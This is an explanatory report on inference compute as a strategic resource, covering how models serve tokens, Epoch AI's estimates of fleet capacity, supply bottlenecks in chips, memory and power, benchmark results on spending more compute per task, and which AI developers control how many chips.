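# Inference compute as a strategic resource in competition between AI developers

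## What is inference compute, and what limits how much of it a developer has?

Inference compute is the computing power used to run an AI model after it has been trained. Chatbots use it for every answer, coding agents use it for every step of their work, and a developer's own researchers use it for every experiment in which a model generates text. It comes from specialised chips in large data centres, mostly the same chips that train models. A company that wants more must wait for the chips to be made, the power to be connected and the data centre to be finished. If a contest with a rival company or state reaches a decisive point before then, both sides have to rely on the compute they already have.

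*Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the AI policy think tank IAPS, compares computing power in general to oil and steel capacity because it is scarce, concentrated in few hands, controllable, and useful both economically and militarily. Besides initial training, the essay says developers need compute for research experiments, generating synthetic data, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and serving users. Most of these uses involve running a model as well as changing one. The essay also describes two views that differ from its own. Some people think compute is one input among many, no more important than talent or data. Others think it is an abundant commodity that nobody can usefully control, because new methods keep getting the same results from less of it. Judging between these views for inference requires knowing how much output a given stock of chips can produce and how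 quickly its owner can add to it.

### Tokens, weights and context

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, a model may handle "unbelievable" as "un", "believe" and "able", according to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026). A model writes by predicting a likely next token, adding it to the text and predicting again. Everything it has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. A large model has about a trillion of them.

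Training sets those numbers. The model works through huge amounts of text or other data, and after each batch the training software adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. Inference applies the weights to new input without changing them. Context length is the number of tokens the model has to take into account when it writes the next one, including the user's question, any attached documents or code, and whatever the model has written so far.

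A developer trains each model a limited number of times, but the compute needed for inference grows with use. In an interview in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, the compute researcher Lennart Heim said that if ten times as many people use AI ten times as heavily, the provider needs close to a hundred times the compute. Larger models also need more compute for each token.

### Why the same chips can usually do both jobs

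Training and inference both consist mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers, so a graphics processing unit (GPU) or similar AI chip that can do one can generally do the other. Training also requires working backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change. A large training run uses thousands of chips working together, while a small group of chips can serve users on its own.

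Chip designers have begun to build separate chips for training and inference. In 2026 Google split its in-house chip into a training version, the TPU 8t, with more processor speed, and an inference version, the TPU 8i, with more memory bandwidth. Vahdat says in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that both can still run various workloads, and presents the split as a gain in efficiency. Nvidia has specialised further. According to More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes*, its general-purpose Rubin chip handles everything, a second chip specialises in reading input, and a third, the Groq, specialises in writing output. The Groq chip can move 150 terabytes of data a second from its on-chip memory, compared with 22 for the Rubin Ultra. Nvidia announced in August 2026 that the Groq 3 LPX, which it sells as an inference accelerator, was in full production. A developer can move general-purpose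 GPUs between training and serving by changing the software, but the share of its fleet that it can move this way shrinks as it puts more of its money into chips like Groq's.

Reinforcement learning, which is central to recent reasoning models, combines training and inference in a single training run. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) describe the loop in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*. The developer gives the model a batch of tasks, and the model writes several attempts at each. A checker scores the attempts, the training software adjusts the weights to favour what worked, and the changed model starts on the next batch. With 500 tasks and 16 attempts at each, for example, the model writes 8,000 full answers before its weights change. The developer cannot reuse old answers for long, because they come from an earlier version of the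 model. It generates the answers with the same software engines that serve customers.

This writing takes up much of the run. Gholipour and colleagues measured it at 49 percent of the time of each training step in their own fairly small runs, and 58 percent when the answers were longer. Earlier measurements that they cite range from roughly 70 to over 90 percent. *TAILROLL* (2026) reports 50 to 76 percent across its workloads. The share rises with the length of the answers, and *SortedRL* (2026) puts it at up to 70 percent of computational resources when answers can run to 16,000 tokens. It also finds that memory bandwidth is the main constraint, as it is when a model serves users. Most of these figures are shares of time, and some of that time is wasted because a few very long attempts hold up the rest of the batch. In the *TAILROLL* measurements, the engines were idle for 17 to 57 percent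 of the generation phase.

When a model writes attempts during training, the chips are doing inference, and they are doing training only when they adjust the weights, although a company's accounts may well record both as training. A developer with ample inference capacity can use more attempts in each training run and serve more customers.

### How a model answers a request

A model handles a request in two stages that depend most on different parts of the hardware. In the first, called prefill, it processes all the input tokens at the same time, so the chips use each weight they fetch from memory in many calculations before they need the next one. Processor speed therefore limits how fast prefill runs.

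During prefill, the chips also start to fill the key-value cache, or KV cache. For every token, the model computes keys and values, which are numbers it uses to take that token into account when processing later ones. The cache keeps these numbers in memory so that the chips don't have to recompute them for the whole text at every step, and it grows with the length of the context.

The second stage, decode, produces the answer one token at a time, since each token depends on the ones before it. At each step, the chips have to read the weights and the cache from memory again, but they do only a little arithmetic with each number, so much of the processor sits idle. Decode speed is therefore limited mainly by memory bandwidth, the amount of data that the memory can deliver per second. This is why AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor.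 It is also why Nvidia's H20, a chip with a weakened processor for the Chinese market, can still be good at inference.

Providers partly solve this problem by batching, which means serving many users in the same step. The chips read the weights once for the whole batch, but they must read a separate cache for each user because each conversation is different. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that this part of decode stays limited by memory bandwidth however large the batch is. According to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (Ho, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-397B model needs 15 gigabytes of cache at every step for one user with a context of a million tokens, about as much data as the 17 billion weights it uses for a token. The paper calculates that with large batches and contexts of that length, reading the caches takes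 over 94 percent of each decode step in current models of the usual design.

Batching more users' requests together on a machine also increases the total number of tokens it produces, up to a point, but makes each user wait longer for an answer. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* studies this trade-off between speed and cost in detail. A fleet's capacity can therefore only be given for a particular model, context length and speed.

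### Epoch AI's estimate of capacity

The fullest public attempt at such a figure is *Is a compute crunch coming?*, published by the research institute Epoch AI in May 2026. It estimates how many tokens a second the world could produce if all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips ran one model, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks with 72 chips each, or 3.4 million chips in total. Kimi K2.6 has a mixture-of-experts design, so it uses only 32 billion of its trillion weights for any one token.

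Epoch AI bases its calculation for one GB200 rack on a request with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. For each stage, it works out how long the arithmetic and the data movement would each take, and assumes that the stage takes the longer of the two times.

- In prefill, the arithmetic takes about 1 millisecond per user. Fetching the weights, 500 gigabytes in compressed form, takes 0.9 milliseconds for the whole batch, and writing the caches adds almost nothing. With more than a handful of users, the arithmetic decides.
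- In decode, the rack has to fetch those 500 gigabytes a thousand times over, once for each output token, which takes 868 milliseconds however many users share the batch. Reading the caches adds about 0.5 milliseconds per user. The arithmetic takes no more than about 0.5 milliseconds per user, so data movement decides.

Providers can overlap the stages, so that the processors read new users' input while the memory is busy with other users' output. The time for a whole batch of *B* users, in milliseconds, is then the larger of total arithmetic and total data movement:

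time = max(1.5 × *B*, 869 + 0.5 × *B*)

A single user would get 1,000 tokens in about 0.87 seconds, and the rack would produce about 1,150 tokens a second. With 100 users, the batch still takes only 0.92 seconds, and output rises to about 109,000 tokens a second. At roughly 870 users, the two terms are equal and output reaches about 670,000 tokens a second. Beyond that point the processors are fully busy, so additional users share the same total output. With inputs of 25,000 tokens, the limit falls from 870 users to 130, because the work of relating each token to all the earlier ones grows with the square of the input's length.

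Epoch AI then refines the estimate by accounting more exactly for the extra work of long contexts and by including speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model predicts the next several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. This gives about 610,000 tokens a second for an ideal rack (640,000 elsewhere in the article). Real machines fall short of their specifications, so Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture. In the best fit, processors ran at 65 percent of their rated speed and memory at 30 percent, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token, which lowers the estimate for a GB200 rack to about 400,000 output tokens a second.

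Epoch AI assumes users will accept speeds as low as 35 tokens a second, which is about the speed at which Moonshot serves the model. Dividing the totals by 35 gives the number of agents, or copies of the model working on tasks, that could generate tokens at that speed at once.

| Input and output tokens per request | Output tokens per second, all GB200 and GB300 racks | Agents writing 35 tokens a second |
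|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | about 570 million |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | about 170 million |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | about 14 million |

No developer owns all these racks, so a per-rack estimate is easier to apply to a company. At short context, one GB200 rack could keep about 11,400 agents generating text, with their caches filling roughly a quarter of its memory. At 128,000 input tokens, the average rack in the estimate could support about 300 agents. The short context is somewhat longer than the average query on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models. Typical coding agent requests are about 25,000 tokens long, and long coding sessions reach several hundred thousand.

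### What the estimate takes for granted

The number of tokens a fleet can produce depends heavily on the model it runs. When the article appeared, Kimi K2.6 was the most capable open model on Epoch AI's index, level with GPT-5 in August 2025 and 8 points behind GPT-5.5. OpenAI and its closed competitors do not publish their models' architectures, but OpenAI charges 7.5 times as much per output token for GPT-5.5 as Moonshot does for Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI infers from this price difference, and from a guess about profit margins, that GPT-5.5 is significantly larger. A fleet running a larger model of similar design would produce fewer tokens, while one running a closed model that needs less memory to store its context might produce more.

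The estimate also covers only about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power as of the end of 2025, which makes it too low, and assumes that all of those chips are installed, working and used only for inference, which makes it too high. The calibration is also less precise than the round figure of 400,000 suggests. Before the adjustment, the model overstated real results by a factor of five on average, though by less in high-output runs, and the largest run used much less hardware than a full rack.

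The long-context figure of 14 million is probably too low for agents, because it treats each request as a single turn. Epoch AI assumes that the model reads 128,000 tokens from scratch to write 1,000. A working agent usually adds a little to an existing session, and if the provider has kept that session's cache, the model doesn't have to reread most of the tokens. Agents also spend part of their time writing nothing while they wait for programs to run or web pages to load. The 14 million is best treated as an order of magnitude, and neither it nor the 570 million is a count of human workers, since neither measures the quality of the work.

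Most of these doubts do not undermine the difference between the short and long cases, which is a factor of forty with the same chips and the same model. Knowing the context length that agents need is therefore more useful for estimating how many a developer could run in an emergency than having a more precise chip count.

### How long it takes to add more

A developer's capacity rests on chips, memory, packaging, power and buildings, and a shortage of any one of them holds up the rest.

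The chips come from a few factories, most of them owned by the Taiwanese company TSMC. SemiWiki quotes TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, telling analysts in 2026 that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full production. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* dates the next plants for 3-nanometre chips to the first half of 2027 in Taiwan, the second half of 2027 in Arizona and 2028 in Japan. In the meantime, TSMC is converting older production lines. Heim told Scientific American that a chip factory running at less than 80 percent of capacity would bankrupt its owner, so TSMC does not build new ones just because a customer hopes to need more chips.

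High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is even scarcer. HBM is a type of DRAM, and three companies, Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix, make about 90 percent of the world's DRAM. It also draws on the same supply of silicon wafers as the memory in phones and laptops. According to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*, all three companies expect long shortages despite large expansions, and Micron's chief executive expects supply to be "much tighter" in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026. According to Heim, the cause is that the memory makers lack clean-room space and the few firms that can build it are fully booked. Because decode depends on memory bandwidth, this shortage affects inference more directly than any other.

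Memory and processor must then be combined in one package, with connections fine enough to carry the data between them. TSMC's process for this, CoWoS, is another bottleneck. According to t.media, Wei said that demand for it is growing by roughly 80 percent a year and that the company is trying to triple its capacity quickly.

Power can take longer to secure than any other input. According to Electrical Contractor's *How long does it take to power a data center*, an American utility needs four years or more to connect a large site, including studies, permits, and new lines and substations, up from 12 to 18 months in 2022. Manufacturers need two to four years to deliver a large transformer. Vahdat, writing for a company that designs its own chips, calls power a binding constraint alongside chip supply.

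Data centers take less time to build than to connect to the grid. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) cites Epoch AI's range of just over one year to about 3.6 years between the start of construction and operation for very large sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* says that the largest have gone from empty land to operation in under two years. The quickest of the first gigawatt-scale sites, xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, was planned to take 12 months, according to Quartz (2026). These durations probably understate build times, because Epoch AI dates each milestone to the earliest point at which it expects a site to have reached it. Builders facing a four-year wait for the grid would struggle to meet these timelines without supplying their own power, as the biggest projects plan to do.

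An ordinary existing data centre lacks the wiring and cooling for Nvidia's Blackwell and Kyber racks, so a developer that has the chips may still have nowhere to install them. Centrum.cz's *Nvidia Kyber navýší spotřebu racku na 75násobek aktuálního průměru* reports figures from the AI researcher Jessie Dong for how much power a rack draws: about 8 kilowatts on average in existing buildings, about 120 for Nvidia's Blackwell generation (the GB200 and GB300), and 600 for the coming Kyber design.

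Total inference capacity is still growing quickly despite these limits. Epoch AI expects world capacity, for a fixed model and context length, to multiply by 3.4 each year, though it finds that demand is growing faster. Spread evenly, that is about 11 percent a month. This growth comes from orders placed long before, so ordering more chips today adds no capacity this month. An individual developer's capacity increases in jumps, when a site opens that it contracted for a year or more earlier.

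Within weeks, a developer can rent existing chips if their owner will give them up, but this only moves capacity from one holder to another. It can also get more out of the chips it already has. Ho and colleagues had models identify which parts of a long text they needed, so that the chips could skip the rest of the cache. Across 15 tasks, this reduced the amount of context that Gemma-4-31B had to consult by 46 percent and lowered its accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. For Qwen-3.6-27B, the saving averaged 20 percent and varied between 6 and 31 percent from run to run. A developer can also switch to a smaller model, accept slower answers or shorten the context. On Epoch AI's figures, agents limited to 8,000 tokens of input instead of 128,000 would get forty times the output from the same racks.

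## How much more can a model do when it is given more inference compute?

A developer with spare inference capacity can serve more requests, or it can use more compute on each task to get a better result, which is called inference scaling. On some tasks, models keep improving with ten times the usual compute, while on others they stop improving almost immediately.

### Three ways to spend more on a task

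The simplest way to use more inference compute is to let a model reason for longer. Each step of its reasoning builds on the earlier ones, so it can notice a mistake and go back. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) calls this sequential scaling. In parallel scaling, several copies of the model attempt the same task separately, and the developer selects one of their answers. Best-of-N selection takes the answer with the highest score out of N, while majority voting takes the most common one.

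Developers can also divide a task among many agents, with one searching the literature, for example, while another writes code. This saves time when the parts don't depend on each other, but the agents use tokens to keep each other informed, and the results are not always better. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that on one set of open mathematical conjectures, agents that could delegate work to subagents did no better than simpler agents that couldn't.

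In experiments, accuracy has often risen linearly with the logarithm of compute, a pattern that Ellis-Mohr and colleagues also derive from theory. When this pattern holds, each tenfold increase in spending adds about the same number of percentage points to accuracy. If the first such gain costs an extra $9, the next costs $90 and the one after that $900.

Extra inference compute can produce very large gains. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. When its neural network chose moves without any search, it had a rating of 3,055, which is professional level. When the program called the same network thousands of times to look ahead, its rating was 5,185, far above the best human players, who are rated in the low 3,000s. Go suits this method unusually well because the rules are fixed and every game has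 a clear winner.

### Repeated attempts and the need for a checker

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p each time it tries, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all of k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1 percent and k = 100, the chance is 63 percent. It takes about 300 attempts to reach 95 percent.

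Real attempts are rarely independent. If a model lacks an idea that a proof needs, it will probably lack it on every attempt. Two models can therefore have the same benchmark score but gain different amounts from repeated attempts. Suppose each solves 1 percent of 1,000 tasks on the first try. One has a 1 percent chance of solving any task on each attempt, so after 100 attempts at each task it will have solved about 630 of them. The other always solves the same ten tasks and never solves the rest, so it will still have solved ten.

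Different models also tend to fail on the same problems. Epoch AI tested this on FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems, when GPT-5 was new. Together, the other models it had run solved 46 percent of the problems, but only 5 percent that neither GPT-5 nor ChatGPT Agent had solved. Epoch AI estimated that rerunning every model many times would solve at most 70 percent. Later models have passed that limit.

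The formula also assumes that someone can recognise the right answer. With p = 1 percent, 100 attempts will produce about 99 wrong answers and one right one. A checker that accepts 5 percent of wrong answers would let through about five, so an accepted answer would be right only about one time in six. Majority voting doesn't help here either, because the right answer is so rare. Programmers can test code and mathematicians can check formal proofs by computer, but there is no equivalent check for a medical opinion or a research plan.

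In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, let models submit repeated answers to the same question, with and without feedback on whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many disciplines, repeated submissions raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points with this feedback. The gain was 9.3 points when the models received only confirmation that their answer had been saved.

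Even the lower figure overstates the models' performance, because a run counts as a success if any submitted answer was right. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

### Where the curves flatten

The same study provides some of the most useful recent curves of performance against inference spending. McFadyen and colleagues gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, far more tokens than evaluators usually allow. Each model attempted every task five times with feedback and five times without. When a conversation grew too long, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. A run stopped early if the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row.

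The table gives averages across the six models. The last two columns compare one long run with ten short runs that together use the same number of tokens. The ten runs count as a success if any one of them succeeds.

| Benchmark | Tokens per run, usual and extended | Gain from the extension, in points | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (12 problems) | 1 million and 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
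| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 and 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million and 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million and 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench (hard cases) | 16,000 and 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

McFadyen and colleagues treat a model's score curve as flat when, at its final slope, another tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one point. By that standard, all six models' scores flattened on HealthBench within the usual 16,000 tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, five of the six flattened between 64,000 and 5 million tokens, while Claude Opus 4.6 was still improving at the end. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models' scores flattened early and the newer models mostly kept improving, though twelve problems are too few to measure this precisely.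 All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, as were all ten models in a separate set of hacking exercises at 50 million.

If a model's performance doesn't improve with more inference compute, the method may be as responsible as the model. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, between 92 and 100 percent of the unsuccessful runs ended because the model kept repeating itself, before it had used all its tokens. A better way of making it try something new might have made use of the remaining tokens. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple setup throughout and regard their results as a lower bound.

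Newer models made better use of large inference budgets, mainly because they solved harder tasks and did so more consistently. They gained less from splitting the budget into parallel runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did slightly worse with ten short runs than with one long one. Extra compute is therefore worth more to a developer with a better model.

### Sixty-eight open problems

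Benchmarks with known answers can't show whether more compute produces new knowledge. To test this, the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 unsolved conjectures posed or popularised by Paul Erdős, each important enough that a solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model has to prove or disprove them in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, so a computer can check every solution. This removes the problem of recognising the right answer, but the model also has to formalise its proof, which can take considerable work.

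Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, for $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra was able to spend more than intended because the software charged its tokens at about half their eventual price. Its unsuccessful runs cost around $550 each. It also solved a third conjecture for $405, but the researchers left that solution out of the score.

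They then made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and different setups. Across all attempts it solved five:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |

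The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The average cost per solved conjecture therefore rose from about $10,000 to about $44,000. This is only a rough measure of diminishing returns, because some of the money was spent solving the same conjectures again and the extra attempts followed no fixed plan.

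The results also depart substantially from the formula. Astra succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts at the five conjectures it solved. It failed in all 172 attempts at 56 of the others, which it tried between two and five times each. Its average success rate over these 192 attempts was 7 percent. If its chance of success had been the same for each of the 61 conjectures, three attempts at each would have solved about twelve of them. Repetition clearly helped only on Problems 548 and 571, where most attempts failed.

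A model's repeated failure to solve a problem is weak evidence that the next model will fail too. By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 conjectures had solutions, many of them from a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI that month, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). At least five of the 17 must have been among the 56 that Astra had repeatedly failed to solve.

### What a deadline changes

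With enough chips, a developer can run a hundred attempts in the time it takes to run one. It can't speed up a single chain of reasoning this way, because each step must wait for the one before. The same limit applies when agents divide a task. If a share s of the work must happen in sequence and n agents split the rest evenly, the job takes s + (1 − s)/n of the original time. With s = 20 percent, even an unlimited number of agents would work at most five times as fast as one.

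Parallel attempts can still save time when some finish much earlier than others. Astra's six solutions to problem 74 took between 5 and 19 hours, with an average of 11. A developer that started all six at once could have stopped after five hours. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests, ten short runs on FrontierMath did about as well as one run of 10 million tokens, and in parallel they would finish in roughly a tenth of the time. But this only worked when each short run had close to a million tokens. With a smaller total, one long run did better. Each attempt needs a certain amount of time to make progress, and adding more chips doesn't shorten it.

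When attempts are too slow, a developer needs faster steps, and in 2026 AI companies began selling speed separately. Anthropic launched a fast mode for its Claude Opus 4.6 model in February. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* gives the price as $30 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, six times the standard rate, for answers 2.5 times as fast. The premium soon shrank. Anthropic charged $10 and $50 for fast mode on Opus 4.8, and by November it charged $8 and $40 on Opus 5.5 and $16 and $80 on Fable 5.2.

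OpenAI offers the same speed increase, up to 2.5 times, in its *Fast mode for API Customers*. For GPT-6 Astra, the software company CloudZero lists fast-mode prices of $20 and $100, double the standard $10 and $50. Customers who can wait pay $5 and $25, a quarter of the fast-mode prices.

Fast mode's higher price reflects the extra capacity it uses. Vercel's *Claude Opus 5 (Fast)*, a reseller's listing, describes the mode as the same model in a setting that "allocates more compute for quicker output". Smaller batches, for example, would speed up each response but reduce total output. Anthropic recommends fast mode for work with tight deadlines, but sets separate limits on its use and returns customers to standard speed when they reach them.

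Astra's quickest solution for problems 1, 548 and 571 took 20 hours. If it had spent all of that time writing tokens, fast mode, which is 2.5 times as fast, would have cut the time to 8 hours and doubled the $363 cost. If 5 of the 20 hours had gone on running programs and checking proofs, which fast mode doesn't speed up, the solution would still have taken 11 hours. Adding more chips, at either speed, probably wouldn't have produced a solution within six hours, no matter how many were added.

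### Ord's argument about copies, costs and stolen weights

When a model uses more inference compute on each task, the same chips can run fewer copies of it at the same speed. In an October 2025 analysis, Ord uses this point to challenge the assumption in many forecasts that a powerful new model will arrive in very large numbers because the chips that trained it can immediately run millions of copies. He considers a scenario in which training alone takes models no further than about the level of GPT-5, and further improvement comes from spending more inference compute on each task. If each task needs a hundred times as much, chips that could have run a million copies could run only 10,000, or the full million at a hundredth of the speed.

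The first systems to match human workers would also cost more to run if developers reached that level by using more inference compute on each task rather than through training. Each tenfold increase in inference compute could multiply the running cost by up to ten, so these systems might cost more than human workers at first. Governments and safety researchers could then study them before they changed the economy. Systems that reached human level through training might be much cheaper than people from the start, and their developer could reinvest the profits in more chips and more copies.

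Stolen weights would also become less useful, because a thief would avoid the cost of training but still have to pay for the chips to run the model at scale. Openly published weights would likewise be less useful to their users and less dangerous. Ord makes an exception for someone who needs only a few answers, such as a person seeking information for a chemical or biological weapon. That person could spend heavily on each question, so a weaker model might be good enough. Ord also applies this reasoning to laws that rely on training compute.

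All of this depends on the model needing the extra inference every time somebody uses it. Ord also describes how a developer could avoid that by letting a model reason at length, training a new model to give the same answers directly, and repeating the process with the new model. AlphaGo Zero improved this way. If the method worked for language models, the developer would pay for the long reasoning during training, the finished model would be cheap to copy, and its weights would be worth stealing. Ord thought this could plausibly work, but as of October 2025 he had not seen any developer succeed.

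### How quickly the costs fall

Ord's argument describes a model when it is released. Prices show how long the disadvantage lasts. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) compiles the cost of running models on three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. It uses the cost of the whole test rather than the price per token. This matters because newer models often cost less per token but generate many more tokens.

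Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year among the models that offered the best performance at their price. The factor was 5.3 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions (90 percent confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5), and 11.7 on competition mathematics (5.3 to 25.9). On SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, the estimate was 4.7, but it was based on so few models that the data are also consistent with no fall in cost.

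At that rate, a hundredfold increase in cost disappears in two to three years. A system that cost ten times as much as a human worker at launch would cost the same as the worker 12 to 17 months later, if the trend extended to such systems.

A developer with a fixed number of chips would recover more slowly, because some of the fall in prices comes from competition and better hardware. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold reduction a year to better models and software. With those improvements alone, the developer would take a little over four years to get back to its original number of copies. If its fleet also grew 3.4-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI expects for world inference capacity, it would take about two years.

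Meanwhile, the best available performance keeps getting more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, although these estimates rest on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark. About half of the improvement over time on GPQA-Diamond was associated with higher spending, but the share was much smaller in mathematics and software. These results support Ord's view that the newest abilities are costly at first, but they suggest that the high cost of any particular ability lasts a few years at most.

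Falling inference prices help someone who has stolen a model's weights less than they help an ordinary customer. Gundlach and colleagues found that developers of closed models almost never change a model's price after launch, so customers save by switching to newer models that do the same work for less. A thief can run the stolen model on better chips with better software, but it will still need as much reasoning for each task as it did when it was stolen.

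## Who controls inference capacity, and how scarce is it?

How much inference a developer can spend on a task depends first on how many chips it can use, and no leading developer publishes a count. The best public estimates come from Epoch AI, which counts the chips that each developer uses, whoever owns them. It converts every type of chip into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed on paper. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put OpenAI at about 1.7 million at the end of 2025 and Anthropic at 1 million or more. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) followed in September with estimates for five developers:

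| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90 percent range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Power capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google's whole fleet and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power capacity |
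| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta's whole fleet and a guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | Its data centres in Memphis |

The figures for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip makers had sold about 20 million by then, but new chips take time to install. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six. The five developers' share would be 38 percent in the first case and about half in the second. The second figure is too high, because a longer delay would also mean fewer working chips at Google and Meta, so the five probably had less than half. Smaller developers, companies running open models, and systems that recommend posts and advertisements probably account for much of the rest.

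The totals include chips that developers use for research and training, so they show the most that each could devote to inference. They also leave out memory bandwidth, so two fleets of the same size in H100-equivalents can produce different amounts of text.

### How the estimates work

OpenAI's figure is one of the firmest because the company disclosed how much power its data centres could draw: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts power into numbers of chips. An H100 and its share of the surrounding equipment draw about 1,450 watts, while a GB200 chip draws about 2,090 watts and is 2.5 times as fast. At those rates, 1.9 gigawatts could run 1.3 million H100s, or enough GB200s to equal 2.3 million H100s. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI bought the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling at the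 time, which gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025 gives 1.64 million.

Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's capacity relies on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had an interest in making Anthropic look small, so Epoch AI allows for a larger error. Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less arithmetic per watt than Nvidia's newest, probably used about half of this power. Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much on compute as OpenAI in 2025, which seems too little for a company with nearly three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, which would explain the difference. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic spent $2.33 billion on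 compute in the first half of 2025. If the reported $6.8 billion for the whole year covers the same costs, it spent almost twice as much in the second half, which fits a late expansion.

The Google estimate involves more guesswork. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 3.4 million were running. Its finance chief said about half of its machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud, which rents chips to other companies and serves Gemini to businesses. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models and research used 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the other half, or 46 percent of the total, with a plausible range of 32 to 67 percent. DeepMind may well have had more compute than OpenAI. Meta's figure is similarly uncertain because nobody outside the company knows how much of its compute goes to selecting posts and advertisements.

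Spending is the best guide so far to who controls compute in 2026. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, after $8.95 billion in the first half. Even with no growth in the fourth quarter, it would spend about $29 billion in 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his company would spend $50 billion. Anthropic's spending would therefore rise from 42 percent of OpenAI's to nearly 60 percent, though the two companies may not get the same number of chips per dollar.

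### Renting from competitors

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip owners*, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute and Meta about a tenth.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop their own models. According to NDTV Profit's *Hyperscalers Turn Rivals?*, Anthropic warned investors that these competitors could restrict its access to compute or charge more for it. The warning appeared in its S-1, the document a company files in the United States before it sells shares to the public.

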